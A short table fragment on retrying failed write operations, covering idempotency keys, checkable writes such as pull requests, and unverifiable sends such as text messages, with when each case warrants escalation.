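| Write with a key | Charging a card | Transient, if the code resends stored requests | Resends the same request under the same key | When the key may have expired, the service reports a mismatch, or a stored error leaves the outcome unclear |
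| Write that the code can check | Opening a pull request | Temporary; other code requests a replacement after the check | Waits for the service's longest delay, then searches for the marker | When the contents differ, or nothing turns up and the service states no longest delay |
| Write with neither a key nor a check | Sending a text message through a service that keeps no searchable list | Temporary | Marks the outcome as unknown and does not repeat the action | Before any repeat, and before the first attempt if a mistake would be costly |
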